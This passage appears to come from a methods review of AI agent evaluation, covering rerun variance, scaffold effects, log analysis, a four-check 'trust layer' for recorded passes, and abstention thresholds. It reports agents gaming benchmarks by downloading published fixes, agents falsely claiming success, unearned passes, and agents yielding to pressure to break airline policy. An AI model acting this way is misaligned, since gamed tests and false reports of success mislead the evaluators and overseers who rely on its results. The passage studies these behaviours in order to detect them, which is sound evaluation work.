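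Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, appear to need far less data. They ran three models in two scaffolds ten times each on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, at two randomness settings. The highest and lowest scores for the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that two runs per agent are usually enough to detect a five-point difference, or three where results vary most. Their calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so researchers can use it to judge whether the gap would reappear on those tasks. Miller's formula treats the tasks as a sample and estimates whether the gap would appear on new tasks of the same kind, which is closer to what people mean by ability.

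Three attempts at one task don't count as three independent tasks. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, accounts for this by drawing tasks at random with replacement thousands of times, keeping all three attempts at each task together. Each draw uses the same tasks for every scaffold, and the spread of the results gives the confidence interval. Miller found that ignoring groups of related questions can make the standard error a third of its correct size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

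That work also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be noise. Rerunning an unchanged agent also shows how much scores vary by chance. In Liu and Han's first round of runs with one DeepSeek model, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second round, one scaffold trailed another by a statistically significant 3.4 points. Over both rounds, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

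Testing for an interaction, such as whether a prompt helps model A more than model B, takes more data than testing for a simple difference because it compares two gains, each with its own noise. If the runs are independent and equally noisy, detecting a five-point difference between the gains takes about twice as many tasks as detecting a five-point gain for one model.

### The scaffold as a third cause

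In some reported results, changing the scaffold affected the score more than changing the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. On biology data in *SpatialBench* (2025), the same model scored 38.4%, 48.1% and 61.7% with three different scaffolds. With Claude Code, Opus led the smaller Sonnet model by only three points.

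Starace tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA. Claude Opus 4.7's scores with the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 points on the harder questions when he excluded runs affected by a software defect, and by 14 points when he counted those runs as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the scaffolds differed in more than how the agent planned its work. The results didn't support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

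Liu and Han found much smaller effects. They compared the scaffolds Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, the last of which gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hard tasks, the scaffolds' average scores across seven models differed by at most 1.5 points. Changing the scaffold altered the result on 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold.

There were exceptions for particular models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed both alternatives by 8 to 9 points on 445 other tasks, probably because it didn't ask the model to continue when a response reached the length limit. This happened in 34 episodes, 33 of which failed. Raising the limit on affected tasks increased passes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though this could have been chance (p = 0.076). With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, but the two were less than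 two points apart on the larger set.

The findings may differ because Liu and Han tested mature coding tools on the kind of work they were built for. They also point out that many earlier comparisons used single runs and that some scaffolds weren't properly connected to the benchmark. In one study they cite, the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to find and operate specialist scientific models, for example to estimate from images how far away galaxies are. They ran every combination of five factors five times: the information in the prompt, the agent's use of written reasoning, instructions to check its answer, the time limit and the size of the underlying model.

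On the three tasks where the specialist model was stronger than the agent's own model, information had a larger effect than any other factor. Each factor's effect is the range of average scores across its settings, divided by the variation between repeated runs. The effect was 1.5 to 1.9 for information and 0.2 to 1.3 for model size. This ranking depends on the range of settings tested. Information ranged from nothing extra to a full recipe, while the models were three sizes from one family. In tests of Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had the largest effect.

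The factors also interacted. A longer time limit helped all three models finish more often, but it raised the average quality of finished answers for the largest model and lowered it for the other two. A study that tested only the largest model would have concluded that extra time improves answer quality.

In 42% of combinations, the agent finished in some runs of the same setup but not in others. Even among serious attempts, differences between setups explained only 46% of the variation in scores. A standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k runs as kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the reliability of one run. With ρ = 0.46, the average of five runs has a reliability of about 0.81, which fits the researchers' advice to use about five.

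A claim that one model is more capable than another is stronger if the gap in their scores appears in at least two scaffolds and is larger than the difference between reruns. A gap that appears in only one scaffold is evidence only about that combination of model and scaffold.

### What logs add

Researchers can use logs to check whether an intervention changed the behaviour it was meant to change. Of the five factors Wiedmann and colleagues studied, telling agents to check their answers had the smallest effect. But in the logs, the share of runs that checked the answer against reference data rose only from 19% to 22% under the strongest instruction, and most runs checked only the format. The weak effect therefore doesn't show that checking is useless. When the researchers gave agents a tool that scored their current answer, that share roughly tripled and scores rose on every task.

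Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, used logs to find faults in τ-bench's airline tasks. They looked for tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks on which stronger models failed more often. Model judges then read the logs and reference solutions without seeing the scores, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had reference solutions that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous customer instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

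Average pass^5 for 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0% after the researchers excluded 25 faulty tasks. Much of this rise follows from how they looked for faulty tasks. The two averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the excluded tasks, and removing the half of a test that almost every model fails nearly doubles the average. The evidence that the benchmark understated ability is the errors in those tasks, since the rise alone could not establish this.

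Logs can also show that agents with similar scores behave differently. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends checking logs before interpreting scores. Its example is a search for refusals in a cybersecurity benchmark. A refusal counts as a failure even if the agent could have done the task.

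Finding a behaviour in the logs doesn't show that it caused the result. If agents check their work more often in successful runs, checking may have helped, or the tasks may have been easier and left more time for checking. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise against causal claims without an experiment. They also recommend comparing automatic labels with human ones because model judges make mistakes. They argue, however, that finding a particular behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the whole task.

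Reading logs can also reveal shortcuts before they distort a comparison. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked internet access, which let them compare scaffolds on the agents' own repairs.

### Four checks on a recorded pass

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* combines several of these ideas to decide whether a recorded success deserves to be trusted:

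- **Regrading.** Software runs the benchmark's own grader again on the saved work.
- **Earned result.** Software looks for each answer in the output of the agent's commands and in the material it read. A model judge examines unclear cases.
- **Honest claim.** The check compares the agent's final message with the regraded result.
- **Stability.** The agent attempts the task five times, and the results must stay in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

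The researchers applied the checks to Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, and to Terminal-Bench. A passing result can fail more than one of the checks.

| Result | Agents' Last Exam (84 passes) | Terminal-Bench (180 passes) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed regrading | 34 | 24 |
| Not clearly earned | 31 | 19 |
| False claim of success | 7 | 12 |
| Unstable | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

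The check for an earned result bears most directly on ability. On Agents' Last Exam, 12 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 18 passes failed this check, compared with 3 of Claude Opus 5's 20. But the check is unreliable when the agent's code has written the answer. When the researchers planted correct answers that the agent hadn't worked out, it caught only 2 of the 45 that the agent's code had written, compared with 36 of the 38 that appeared in no command output.

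The 22.6% figure leaves out some passes that reflect ability. An agent that honestly passes a task in two of five attempts can do the task, but it fails the stability check. A pass also fails regrading if the grader can't run offline, and excluding such tasks raises the share to 25.7%. The stability result is also noisy. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 25.3% of 87 tasks changed band in one set of runs, but 46.0% of a 50-task subset did in another.

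### When restraint is itself an ability

Habits and abilities overlap, so these tests can't separate them completely. For example, an airline agent has to recognise that the policy forbids a cancellation in order to stop before making it. An agent that acts too readily may therefore lack an ability rather than have a bad habit.

A scoring rule with a stated confidence threshold t, like the one proposed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, helps to separate the effect of the reward from the agent's ability. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that such a rule gives a model a reason to abstain when p, its chance of being right, is below t, but doesn't ensure that the model knows p. An agent may misjudge p, which is a lack of ability. It may also judge p well but abstain below a threshold other than t, which reflects its propensity.

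Researchers can test this by varying t and plotting, for each value, the share of questions an agent answers against its accuracy on them. If two agents' results lie on the same curve, the agents are equally good at choosing which questions to answer and differ only in their threshold for answering. If one agent's curve is higher, that agent either knows more or is a better judge of what it knows. In the BFCL matched pairs, telling gpt-5.4 to act barely changed its balanced accuracy, which suggests that the instruction moved only its threshold.

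*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates the threshold for abstaining from models' behaviour. Researchers let models abstain on 1,000 questions from an earlier test, then modelled the chance of abstaining as a function of the model's confidence and the question's difficulty. Asking the model directly is less reliable. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), models' statements about whether they needed a tool were a poor guide to whether they actually needed one.

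*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that one model could be best at every threshold if the instructions state the threshold. But *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cites work arguing that a single model lacks the capacity to do well under every error penalty. If so, even an agent's failure to follow a stated threshold may partly reflect its ability.

Where it is most useful to draw the line between the reward's effect and the agent's ability depends on what the person choosing the agent can change. An airline that writes its own instructions can ignore a habit that one sentence in them reliably corrects. But if customers use the agent without special instructions, the habit affects how well it works for them.
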